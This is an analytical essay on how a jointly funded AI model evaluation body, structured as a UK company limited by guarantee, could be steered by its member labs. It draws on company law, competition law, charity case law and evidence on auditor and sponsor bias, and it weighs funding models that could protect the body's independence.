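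The test for a subsidiary is harder to meet. Under section 1159 of the *Companies Act 2006* (*Meaning of "subsidiary" etc*), a company is a subsidiary of another company that holds a majority of its votes. It is also a subsidiary if the other company is a member and either can appoint or remove most of the board or controls a majority of the votes alone, under an agreement with other members. For a company without shares, the relevant votes are the members' votes at general meetings, under Schedule 6 of the Act. The evaluation body could therefore be Lab A's subsidiary even though it has no shares. With 20% of the votes, Lab A would need a special right to appoint or remove most of the board, or an agreement giving it control of two other labs' votes.

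These tests detect a dominant member or a standing pact well, but they are much less useful when five equal members want the same thing without a pact.

### What one vote each secures

Each member has one vote, so Lab A needs the support of two other labs to remove a director and three to direct the board. Labs C, D and E, which together pay 36% of the budget, can outvote the two labs that pay the other 64%. If votes were proportional to funding, Lab A would have 40% of them. It could then block any special resolution by itself and remove directors with the support of either Lab B or Lab C.

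This protection is useful when Lab A is the only lab with something to hide. A report that its model is dangerous may send customers to its rivals, so they have little reason to help suppress the report. Some rivals may also want a credible tester, because a good result for their own models is worth little if everyone distrusts the body that issued it.

Rivalry can also distort findings in the other direction. Labs B, C and D could use their majority to appoint directors who would treat Lab A's model more harshly than their own models. That is steering too, and giving each member one vote does not protect Lab A from it.

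Competing labs will not always vote against each other. They meet every quarter, so they can trade favours. Lab B might support Lab A's candidate for the board now on the understanding that Lab A will return the favour when Lab B has a bad result. Real labs already work together despite competing. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described safety partnerships among the three labs that had already been running for several weeks. These partnerships may be excellent for safety, but they also give the labs regular opportunities to find other interests they share.

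### When the labs want the same thing

Voting protects a finding only if enough members want to protect it, and they might not when the pass mark is lenient. Suppose the five labs' latest models succeed in 12%, 18%, 24%, 31% and 36% of attempted break-ins. If models fail above 20%, three of them fail. If the board raises the mark to 40%, all five pass without a change to any individual finding.

The two labs that had already passed have a reason to object, because they would lose an advantage over the other three. But their next models will probably be more capable, and a model that breaks into 18% of networks this year may be followed by one that breaks into 30%. A lab that expects its next model to fail may welcome a higher pass mark now. Even if both labs objected, they could not stop the change, because three votes are enough to appoint directors who will raise the mark.

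The labs might also agree on rules that are hard on non-members. Say the body required every developer above a certain size to pay £2m for a test and wait 30 days before releasing a model. Lab A already pays ten times that amount each year, but a small company might have to give up its launch. The members could present the rule as a safety measure, and it might be one, but the small company would have no vote on it. Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" was largely about who writes the rules.

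The same five labs could easily want both a lenient pass mark and expensive entry. Adding more labs would not necessarily help, because they would share many of the same interests. Votes from people who do not sell frontier models would make a difference.

### Where competition law draws the line

The Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 bans anticompetitive agreements between businesses. It can apply to decisions that competitors make through a joint body, so using a guarantee company does not exempt the labs from it.

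A case about scrap cars closely resembles the labs' situation. In 2025, ten carmakers and two trade associations agreed to pay fines of £77.7m, according to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*. In one of their agreements, the manufacturers had undertaken not to advertise that their cars exceeded the legal minimum of 85% recyclability, in order to "avoid a competitive race". One of the associations, ACEA, chaired meetings and intervened when a manufacturer broke the agreement, and the other settled a few disputes. The CMA treated the agreement as unlawful because of its aim and made no finding about whether it had affected competition or customers.

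Member labs would be doing much the same thing if they agreed never to advertise that their models had beaten the evaluation body's pass mark. They would also take an obvious risk by using the body's meetings to share prices or confidential launch plans, or by agreeing on a standard to keep smaller rivals out. The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) has chapters on exchanging information and on setting standards, and one of its worked examples concerns standards that competitors cannot meet.

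None of this makes joint testing unlawful. An agreement that restricts competition can still be exempt if it brings real benefits, restricts no more than it needs to, gives consumers a fair share of the gains and does not eliminate competition. A demanding test open to every developer on equal terms should be much easier to defend than one designed around the members' own products.

In the United States, the argument has been about the pace of development. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI down, which they believe may have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive,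 Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an exemption a ruse. A joint tester does not have to coordinate release dates, but it would come close to doing so if its members agreed to hold back every model until the tests were finished.

Competition law is also slow. Most of the carmakers kept to their advertising agreement from 2002 until 2017, and the fines came almost eight years later. But the law does give each member a reason to report the others. Mercedes-Benz took part in both of the carmakers' agreements and was not fined, because it had reported them to the CMA. An outvoted lab could do the same without a majority if the others had broken competition law.

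## Whose interests must directors and members serve?

An outvoted lab could also turn to company law. Directors must serve the evaluation body even if a lab appointed them, while the labs, as members, have much more freedom to pursue their own interests.

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, directors have several duties that bear on a finding, and they owe these duties to the company, not to the member that nominated them. They must follow the articles and use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. They must promote the company's success and exercise independent judgement. They must also avoid situations in which their own interests, or their duties to someone else, could conflict with the company's.

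What counts as success depends on what the founders write in the articles. By default, directors must do what they believe in good faith will benefit the "members as a whole". If the company has purposes beyond its members' benefit, section 172 requires directors to pursue those purposes instead. The model articles state no purpose, so a director of a body that adopted them unchanged could argue that it existed to benefit five AI labs. That director could in good faith vote to raise the pass mark from 20% to 40% so that every lab's model would pass. The vote would be much harder to defend if the articles committed the body to finding and publishing the dangers of frontier models.

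### A director on Lab A's payroll

In the invented example, Lab A's head of security joins the board as the lab's nominee director. Lab A still pays her salary, and she owns some of its shares. The board will soon vote on whether to publish the finding that Lab A's model can break into company networks.

Her nomination creates no duty to Lab A, as the Court of Appeal held in Hawkes v Cuddy, quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009). Her job at Lab A does create a duty to it, but that cannot reduce the duties she owes the evaluation body when she acts as its director. She may consider Lab A's interests, provided she genuinely believes her decision is best for the body.

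The labs could loosen these duties only a little, judging by a High Court ruling described in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2008). If all five agreed, they could release a director from the duty to exercise independent judgement on a specific matter, such as negotiating Lab A's access agreement with the body. The judge expected a director released in this way to stay out of the board's discussion and vote. He doubted that members could release a director from the general duty to act in the company's best interests.

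Nominees sometimes lose in court. *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders*, by the law firm CMS, describes a nominee whose company entered into transactions involving securities worth much less than its portfolio. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, treated him as knowing what his appointor knew about their value and found that he had failed to exercise independent judgement. Under a similar approach, if Lab A's private tests showed that its model was more dangerous than the evaluators had found, its nominee's duty to the body might require her to tell the board, while her employment contract forbade it.

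The duties do least to constrain a director who is lenient and sincere. Courts don't overrule a director's honest business judgement just because they would have decided differently. Lab A is the body's largest funder, so its nominee could honestly believe that a highly critical report would ruin the body, and vote to delay it.

But she could not delay it in secret. In the UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), a company and its investors had agreed to work towards a sale by the end of 2019. Francesco Costa, the chairman, ran the sale process and thought waiting would bring a better price, so he delayed the sale while letting the other directors believe it was on track. The court held that good faith covers a director's conduct as well as his beliefs, so Costa had breached his duty even if he sincerely thought the delay was best for the company. A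 nominee who told the board that a report was nearly ready, while asking the editors to hold it until after Lab A's launch, would be in a similar position.

### Does article 14 take away her vote?

Article 14 of the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Guarantee* applies to board decisions "concerned with" an actual or planned "transaction or arrangement with the company" in which a director has a personal interest. That director does not count towards the vote or the quorum, the minimum number of directors needed for a decision.

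A contract to rent computers from Lab A is clearly a transaction or arrangement with the body, and so is the agreement under which Lab A hands over its model. A decision to publish a report is not obviously one, because the body is telling the public what it found. The article also lets an interested director vote on certain guarantees, purchases of the company's securities and staff benefits, which suggests that the drafters had financial dealings in mind.

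The opposite can reasonably be argued, because "arrangement" is wider than "contract" and "concerned with" is a loose phrase. If the access agreement gave Lab A 14 days to comment on a draft, a vote to publish might partly be a vote on how to apply that agreement. Whether the nominee could vote on the finding might then depend on the wording of the access terms. A vote to raise the pass mark, or to drop network break-ins from next year's tests, would be even further from any dealing with Lab A.

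If someone at the meeting questions whether a director may vote, the question can go to the chair, whose ruling on any other director is final. If the question concerns the chair, the other directors decide. A director who loses her vote under article 14 may still stay in the room, read the draft and argue against it. Three labs can restore her vote by ordinary resolution.

A broad reading of the article could leave a board made up of lab employees unable to act. If a common pass mark counted as an arrangement in which every lab's nominee was interested, none of them would count towards the default quorum of two.

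### What the general conflict duty adds

Section 175 of the Companies Act fills much of this gap. It requires directors to avoid conflicts of interest and conflicts between duties, except those arising from a "transaction or arrangement with the company". Article 14 uses the same phrase, so if a vote on a finding falls outside the article, it should come under section 175.

But section 175 offers weaker protection. Unless the articles prevent it, the other directors of a private company can authorise a conflict, as long as they have enough votes without counting those of the director concerned or any other interested director. The nominees of Labs B to E could authorise her conflict and expect theirs to be authorised later. She could then vote on Lab A's report, though still subject to her other duties. The founders could even permit such conflicts in advance in the articles, because directors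 do not breach their general duties by following the articles' provisions on conflicts.

Section 176 forbids directors from accepting benefits from third parties for what they do on the board. It exempts benefits from whoever supplies the director's services to the company, so Lab A could probably go on paying its nominee's salary. Lab A might even be able to argue that the exemption covers a bonus for a mild finding, but the bonus would still be strong evidence that she had not exercised independent judgement.

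Directors who have never worked for a lab can have conflicts of interest too. Mishcon de Reya's *Directors' duties and conflicts of interest* (2026) describes a director of two aerospace companies who lobbied politicians and misled officials to undermine a deal that the board supported. The High Court found that he hoped a new owner would keep him in a job, and that this gave him a conflict of interest whether or not his other concerns were genuine. An independent director of the evaluation body who was secretly seeking a job at Lab A would have a similar problem.

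### Members can usually please themselves

The members of an ordinary company may generally vote in their own interest. In the UK Supreme Court case *Lehtimäki and others v Cooper* (2020), Lady Arden confirmed that the same principle applies to companies without shares. The main limit is that the majority must make changes to the articles in good faith for the benefit of the company as a whole, but courts accept the members' view of what benefits the company unless no reasonable person could share it.

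Lab A's head of security might therefore both sit on the evaluation body's board and cast Lab A's vote at members' meetings. As a director she would have to put the evaluation body first, but when voting for Lab A she could serve Lab A's interests. She could not use her powers as a director to punish the chair for an accurate report, but she could cast Lab A's vote to remove the chair for that reason.

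### The charity with three members

The members of a charity have less freedom, as the rest of the Lehtimäki case shows. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) is a charitable guarantee company that helps children in developing countries and had more than $4bn in assets. Sir Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper founded it in 2002, when they were married. Its only members were Hohn, Cooper and Marko Lehtimäki, an economist.

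The charity became difficult to run when the marriage broke down. In 2015 the founders agreed that Cooper would resign as a member and director. In return, CIFF would give $360m over five years to Big Win Philanthropy, a new charity she had founded. The grant legally counted as a payment to a director for loss of office, so CIFF's members had to approve it. Hohn and Cooper both had a conflict of interest and would not vote, so the decision was Lehtimäki's alone. He wanted to end the dispute but worried about giving so much money to a charity with a very limited track record. He would not commit to voting for the grant.

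CIFF's directors asked the High Court to decide on the grant for them. The judge found in June 2017 that the grant was in CIFF's best interests, although reasonable people could disagree, and ordered Lehtimäki to vote for it. According to Warshaw, a lawyer at CMS, the Court of Appeal overturned the order in July 2018 because it saw no evidence that he would breach his duty. The Supreme Court restored the order two years later.

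All three courts agreed that Lehtimäki was a fiduciary, meaning someone who must act for another's benefit rather than his own. Lady Arden held that he owed "single-minded loyalty" to the charity's purposes when he voted on the grant. No court had decided the point before, even though about 33,000 registered charities were guarantee companies.

The five justices disagreed about why they could tell him how to vote. Three reasoned that once a court had decided what was best for the charity, voting against it would breach his duty. Lady Arden saw no threatened breach, but thought the danger to CIFF justified a rare exception to the rule that courts do not make fiduciaries' decisions for them. Lord Reed accepted the result "with some reluctance" and doubted that such facts would ever recur.

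The case leaves much room for argument about which members' votes the duty would cover at an evaluation body. Lady Arden tied the duty to votes like the one on the grant, which disposed of the charity's assets, and held that it does not cover every members' resolution. She gave the example of a library whose subscribers vote on the opening hours of a room with a coffee machine, which concerns only them. The duty would surely cover a vote to return £5m to the labs. It might not cover a vote to replace the chair, although there is a good argument that it should if the aim is to soften the body's findings.

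The law on vote-trading is also uncertain. In Bolton v Madden (1873), a court allowed two subscribers to a charity to promise to support each other's choices in its votes. Lady Arden distinguished that kind of vote from a power to veto the use of charitable assets, but did not overrule the case. If Labs A and B made a similar pact over board seats, either side in a dispute over it could cite her judgment.

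A member's duty also comes with no extra right to information. Mills (2020), in *Lehtimaki v Cooper [2020] UKSC 33*, notes that it is not yet clear how this would affect a claim against a member for breach. A lab accused of breaching its duty by its vote might argue in its defence that the directors never showed it the test logs.

### Could the evaluation body be a charity?

A body funded by companies can still be a charity. CIFF received most of its funding from companies that Hohn operated, as Warshaw notes. But members' rights to the body's assets might rule out charity status. Lady Arden discussed a 1951 case in which a company formed for charitable purposes failed to qualify because its preference shareholders had valuable rights if it closed. An evaluation body with unchanged model articles would face a similar objection, since the labs could take its surplus.

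A charity can give its members minor, incidental benefits, but Lab A's benefit could be large if a good test result helped it win contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds. The founders would have to present that gain as a by-product of informing the public. This seems plausible if the body chose its own tests, covered non-members' models and published bad results as readily as good ones, but not if it tested members' models on request and let them advertise the passes.

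Charity status would tighten the rules on directors' conflicts. The board could authorise a conflict only if the constitution gave it that power. The exception for transactions with the company would cover only the kinds of transaction described in the articles.

Membership would become uncomfortable for the labs, because each lab's directors must serve that lab, yet in some votes the lab would have to put the charity's purposes first. Lady Arden thought that a member certainly could not vote on a resolution concerning a benefit to itself that the articles had not authorised. She left open how a member should disclose a conflict or obtain consent for it. CIFF still had one member who could vote after the two founders stood aside, but the evaluation body might have no one left to vote on a question that affected all five labs.

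### Who would go to court?

None of these duties enforces itself, and recent cases took years.

| What went wrong | Who could sue | How long a recent case took |
|---|---|---|
| A director breached a duty to the company | The company, or a member with the court's permission | Aerospace director: conduct in 2022, judgment in 2026 |
| Someone ran the company in a way that unfairly harmed a member | That member | Costa: missed sale in 2019, final ruling in July 2026 |
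| A charity's member breached a duty to its purposes | The Attorney General, or a qualified person with permission from the court or the Charity Commission | CIFF: agreement in 2015, final ruling in 2020 |

Courts can also restrain a threatened breach, which may be much quicker, but somebody has to learn of it in time and have evidence.

If the company is not a charity, only it and its members can use these routes. An evaluator whose report the board had suppressed could not sue the directors for breach of duty, and neither could a foundation that paid part of the budget without being a member. The company could sue, but its board would normally decide whether to, and the board might include the directors who had suppressed the report. A member could petition the court over unfair harm to its own interests. Costa had to buy out the shareholder that sued him. That remedy would not work in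 a company without shares, but the court can make whatever order it thinks fit, so it could presumably regulate the board's conduct instead.

### The vote on Lab A's report

Suppose the board consists of one nominee from each lab, and Lab B's nominee chairs it. The report on Lab A's model is due a week before launch. Lab A's nominee declares her interest and proposes a six-week delay to recheck the logs. The chair rules that article 14 does not apply, and the other directors had already authorised her conflict when she joined. The nominees of Labs B and C, whose models face the same test in the summer, vote with her, and the board approves the delay by three votes to two.

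If all three honestly think the logs need checking, they have probably done nothing wrong. If Lab A's nominee wants to protect the launch, she has breached her duty, but the outcome might have been the same without her, because the other four would have split two against two and the model articles give the chair a casting vote.

Lab D might suspect the real motive. The company must keep a written record of the decision for ten years, but the model articles do not require the directors to record their reasons. Unless somebody had mentioned the launch date in an email, Lab D would have six weeks to find other evidence of the motive and persuade a judge to intervene.

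## How much influence comes from paying the bills?

Lab A could put pressure on the body without a vote. It pays £20m of the £50m budget, and the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Guarantee* let a member leave on seven days' notice. They contain no rule on subscriptions, so unless the founders add one, Lab A can choose each year whether to pay.

If Lab A left and the body went on spending as before, £30m a year would come in and £50m would go out. The £20m gap would use up the £10m reserve in six months. The table gives the same calculation for the other labs, assuming payments arrive evenly through the year. The last column shows how much the remaining income would have to grow to fill the gap.

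| What happens | Yearly gap | How long the reserve lasts | Rise needed in the other labs' payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A leaves | £20m | 6 months | 67% |
| Lab B leaves | £12m | 10 months | 32% |
| Lab C leaves | £10m | 12 months | 25% |
| Lab D leaves | £5m | 24 months | 11% |
| Lab E leaves | £3m | 40 months | 6% |
| Lab A stays but cuts its payment to £12m | £8m | 15 months | 27% |

Lab A and Lab E have one vote each, but if Lab E left, the directors would have more than three years to replace its money. If Lab A left, they would have to act well before the six months ended, because they would need to keep enough cash for notice pay and the rest of the lease. They might have to start closing test programmes within weeks.

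Leaving would also hurt Lab A. It would lose its vote, its rivals would keep publishing results from a tester it had left, and resigning the week after a bad report would look like an admission. A cut at the next budget round is easier to explain as ordinary cost control. In either case, the directors can use the table to work out the lost funding before they approve a report.

### Where else could the money come from?

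Being unable to sell shares probably makes the body only slightly more dependent on its subscribers. Guarantee companies are usually thought to depend more on subscribers because they can't issue shares to replace a lost funder's money. But few investors would put £20m into a non-profit-making tester that had just lost its largest funder, and those who would might include another lab. Shares would matter more at the beginning, when selling them would give the body capital that a departing lab could not easily take back.

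The body could borrow, but a bank would want committed income, and most of that would come from the labs. It could sell tests to governments, insurers and smaller developers, but building up £20m of such sales would take longer than six months. Or it could rely on grants, as METR does. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. According to its donation page, METR also declines gifts made by the labs' employees or at their direction.

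METR gives up a good deal of money for this. Barnes explained that it has to compete with the labs for staff. It is also much smaller than the invented body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates from public information that METR has between 21 and 50 staff, compared with more than 100 technical staff and £66m a year at the UK government's AI Security Institute. On those figures, a body that spends £50m a year looks more like a government institute than a charity-funded one, and without government funding it would probably need money from the labs.

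### A contract that outlasts membership

The founders can make Lab A's money more dependable by separating the duty to pay from membership. Each lab could sign a funding agreement that fixes its payments and requires twelve months' notice to end them. Lab A could still resign as a member within a week and would lose its vote, but it would owe another £20m over the following year. The reserve would start to fall only after that year, so the body would have eighteen months instead of six before its money ran out. If the directors used the notice year to cut costs to £40m, the gap would shrink to £10m and the body would have two years.

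Putting the subscriptions in the articles achieves less. Under the Companies Act 2006, money that a member owes under the constitution is a debt to the company, but a lab that resigned would presumably owe nothing for later years. Nor can a change to the articles make existing members pay more unless they agree in writing. Four labs therefore could not use a special resolution to double Lab E's subscription against its will. This protects small payers from large ones, but it also stops the remaining labs from voting to make each other cover Lab A's share. The founders would need a formula from the start, or an article that lets the directors set the amount.

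A funding agreement also has to be enforceable. English courts do not generally enforce a bare promise to give money, so each lab should either sign a deed, which is binding even if the lab gets nothing in return, or receive something for its payment. A deed better protects the independence of the findings, because a lab that pays for a set number of tests becomes a customer and can complain about the tests it bought.

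A lab's lawyers will want the right to stop paying in some circumstances. Such a right is reasonable if the body leaks the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A right to stop paying if the body damages the lab's reputation would defeat the purpose of committing the money, because the lab could then withdraw funding over an accurate report that its model is dangerous.

Even a well-drafted contract protects the body only until it expires. If all five labs sign for three years on the same day, the whole £50m comes up for renewal at once, and a harsh report in the final spring could cost the body much of its funding. The founders could stagger the renewals, with Lab A's £20m in the first year, £15m from Labs B and E in the second, and £15m from Labs C and D in the third. But Lab A's renewal would still put 40% of the budget at stake in a single year. A rolling contract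 that always has two years left to run would give more protection, because a lab angered by a report could withhold only money that was two years away.

The directors would also have to be willing to enforce the contract. If Lab A stopped paying, they would be suing the body's largest funder while running the body on its reserve and hoping to test the lab's next model.

### Six labs and their auditors

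With pooled funding, several labs pay into one fund, which pays for the evaluations. The more common arrangement is auditee pays, in which each lab chooses and pays its own assessor. American policy moved towards the auditee-pays model in the autumn of 2026.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models internally, have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI firms should police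 themselves.

The accord originally had no dates. Officials met the companies again on 3 December, and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on 6 December that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline. A company could apparently meet its pledge by signing a contract on 30 December, even if it received the first report in 2028.

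Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because the companies hire the auditors.

For the invented body, the accord makes it cheaper for Lab A to leave. Lab A could quit the pool, hire a consultancy for a fraction of £20m and still keep its promise to the White House. But the accord could also give labs a reason to stay. The December commitment is only to hire an external auditor, so a jointly funded body might be able to fill that role for all its members at once. The body would first have to persuade officials that it is "external" to a lab that votes on its board.

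Anthropic has been unusually open about the weakness of its arrangement for funding evaluation. In September it announced that Accenture, a consultancy, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years, and concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". The Next Web's *Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but maintains that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need, and ruled out their holding equity in the company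 they evaluate or depending on it financially.

Accenture could argue that it meets that test better than a pooled body would. Even if Anthropic's entire $1bn went to Accenture, the resulting $200m a year would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70bn, while Lab A provides 40% of the evaluation body's income. But a client's share of total revenue can understate its influence. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $52m from Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Enron was a very important client to the Houston partners who handled its business, and Anthropic may become as important to the Accenture unit that evaluates it.

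Under an auditee-pays model, the auditor depends on the lab for money, and the lab also chooses the auditor. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. A lab that picks its own auditor can do the same, and the auditor knows it. In a pool, a lab cannot reject the tester for one model and keep it for the next, because the only way to reject the tester is to leave the pool.

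A pool is weakest when one member pays a large part of the total. If no lab could pay more than a fifth, losing one would leave a gap of at most £10m, which the reserve would cover for a year. With five members, that cap would require each to pay £10m, more than three times what Lab E pays now. A cap of 15% would need at least seven payers. Pooling also doesn't help when all the payers want the same thing, such as a more generous pass mark.

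### Pollution in Gujarat

The best experiment on who pays the auditor took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years.

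The researchers left 240 factories under the old system. For the other 233 they changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random fifth of the measurements and took them again, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

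Under the old system, the auditors' reports were highly unreliable. They showed only 7% of factories exceeding the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from factory chimneys, while independent engineers' measurements showed 59% exceeding it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The same auditor could be truthful at a factory under the new system and lenient at one under the old, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

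The factories then cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence that choosing and paying one's own auditor can ruin an audit. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. A body that copied only the central fund could not count on an 80% improvement.

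The guarantee form does not by itself provide any of the three parts. It comes closest on central pay, since the company can hold a common fund, but the model articles do not require labs to contribute to one. Random assignment makes little sense with only one tester. The body could draw lots among its own teams, but it might have only one team able to test for network break-ins. Back-checks would need an outside group, with its own access to the models, to repeat a sample of the tests. If the body spent £30m a year on testing and a repeat cost as much as the original, rechecking a fifth of the work would cost £6m a year, more than Lab D's whole payment.

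Two other differences make the comparison less direct. The Gujarat regulator could punish or close a factory, which gave factories a reason to clean up once the readings became truthful. A voluntary body has no such power. Also, a second engineer can check the amount of dust in a chimney, whereas a back-check on an AI model could confirm that it broke into 24% of the practice networks but not whether 20% was the right pass mark.

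### Who sponsors the drug trial?

In medicine, funders seem to influence research less through false measurements than through study design. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. It covers 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug or medical device studies with studies funded in other ways.

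Studies funded by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-funded studies would. The manufacturer-funded studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

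The reviewers did not find the cause in the usual flaws, such as poor randomisation or missing data. By those measures the manufacturers' studies were about as sound as the others, and they were somewhat better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias probably enters when companies design their studies and decide whether to publish them. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival or a low dose of a good one, choose the outcome on which the drug does best, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. These choices resemble the early stages of Lab A's test, when somebody decides what to measure and where to set the pass mark. An outsider who checked only whether the evaluators had followed their method would miss these choices.

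None of the 75 papers was an experiment with randomly assigned sponsors, and some of the gap could exist because companies pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to believe in. The evidence is weakest on side effects, the nearest thing in medicine to a finding that a model is dangerous. The best estimate was that manufacturers' studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harms, but the range was 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be in either direction.

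A drug company that sponsors a study usually has more control over it than a member lab would have over an evaluation funded from a pool. The review is therefore more relevant to arrangements where the auditee pays its own auditor than to the five labs' pool, unless Lab A's contribution also gives it a say in the yearly testing plan.

### Making the money harder to withdraw

Nobody has shown which funding model would suit AI testing best. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a regulator's fund, businesses that use AI and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of payment, alone or in combination. They found the evidence on these alternatives too limited to recommend one and called for more research. They were most interested in insurers and regulators, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This gives insurers good reason to want an accurate report, but not necessarily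 a public one, since they could use the information to set prices and keep it from competitors.

The alternatives in use elsewhere each weaken a funder's threat to leave, at a cost.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms, is funded through an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take back money it has already given. Kalkar and colleagues put the initial funding at $130m over six years. The trust also holds the Board members' contracts, and its trustees, who serve fixed terms, must approve any termination, so Meta cannot fire a member over an unwelcome decision. But Meta tops up the trust from time to time, and the Board could not continue without that money.

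The five labs could put £150m into a trust, enough for three years. If Lab A resigned after the first year, its £60m would stay in the trust. Depending on the trust's terms, Lab A might also be unable to recover the money by suing the body. English law rarely enforces a trust for a non-charitable purpose, so the founders might need a charity or a second company to hold the fund. By the third year, though, the directors would be hoping for more money, and a lab could threaten to withhold its share of the next three years' funding.

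An endowment would end that cycle. To produce £50m a year at a 4% return, it would have to hold £1.25bn, similar in scale to the $2bn or more that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. The labs could probably afford it, but they would give up all financial influence over a tester before seeing any of its reports. If testing costs grow with the models, £50m a year might also soon be too little.

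The US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. The institute keeps its funders away from its science through a research committee and a review committee, which work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

If a government paid half of the evaluation body's budget and the labs halved their payments, Lab A's departure would leave a gap of £10m, which the reserve could cover for a year. This assumes that the grant is a fixed sum. Governments often match private money pound for pound, and on those terms Lab A's departure would also remove £10m of public money. The gap would then be back to £20m, and the reserve would last only six months.

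A government has its own interests. It may want the labs to build data centres in the country, or want to use their models in its armed forces. Ministers can also cut a budget as easily as a lab can. Government money helps most when the government's interests differ from the labs'.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the auditors of American public companies. Federal law requires those companies and stockbrokers to pay it fees, and a company that refuses faces legal action. No single company can therefore cut off the PCAOB's money by resigning or in response to a harsh inspection.

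The PCAOB's fee funds the inspection of auditors, but companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves, so it doesn't solve the problem of auditees paying, though people sometimes cite it as a solution. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has collected fees from drug companies since 1992 to pay for its reviews of their products, might be a closer parallel.

A guarantee company cannot create a compulsory fee, because its articles bind only its members, who can leave. Parliament would have to pass a law to create one, and Lab A would then have a reason to lobby whoever approved the budget. But that pressure would fall on one public decision a year instead of private decisions at five labs.

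In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed combining several of these ideas. A public or standalone oversight body would decide which organisations are qualified to evaluate AI. A fund administrator, with its own governance, would collect fees from the companies, choose the evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the administrator. Britain's press and advertising regulators already get their money through separate funding bodies, though without all of these safeguards.

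Under the proposal, companies would pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their models require. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the test, and an allocation committee would judge their competence before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed milestones, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for each failure discovered. It would also hold a protected reserve for repeat tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto those tests.

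This would supply two parts of the Gujarat package: central pay and assignment by someone other than the auditee. The protected reserve could pay for something like the third. At the invented body, the people who wrote the report on Lab A's model would then not have to ask Lab A for next year's money.

But the plan by Kalkar and colleagues assumes a market of evaluators that does not exist yet. An administrator cannot rotate evaluators if the five labs fund only one, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that most of the institutions in their plan, including the administrator, have yet to be built. All four of them belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, which may make them more optimistic than the labs about who will pay. Their plan also relies on a law that compels companies to contribute, but California's new scheme for recognising evaluators, which they describe, does not require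 any developer to use one.

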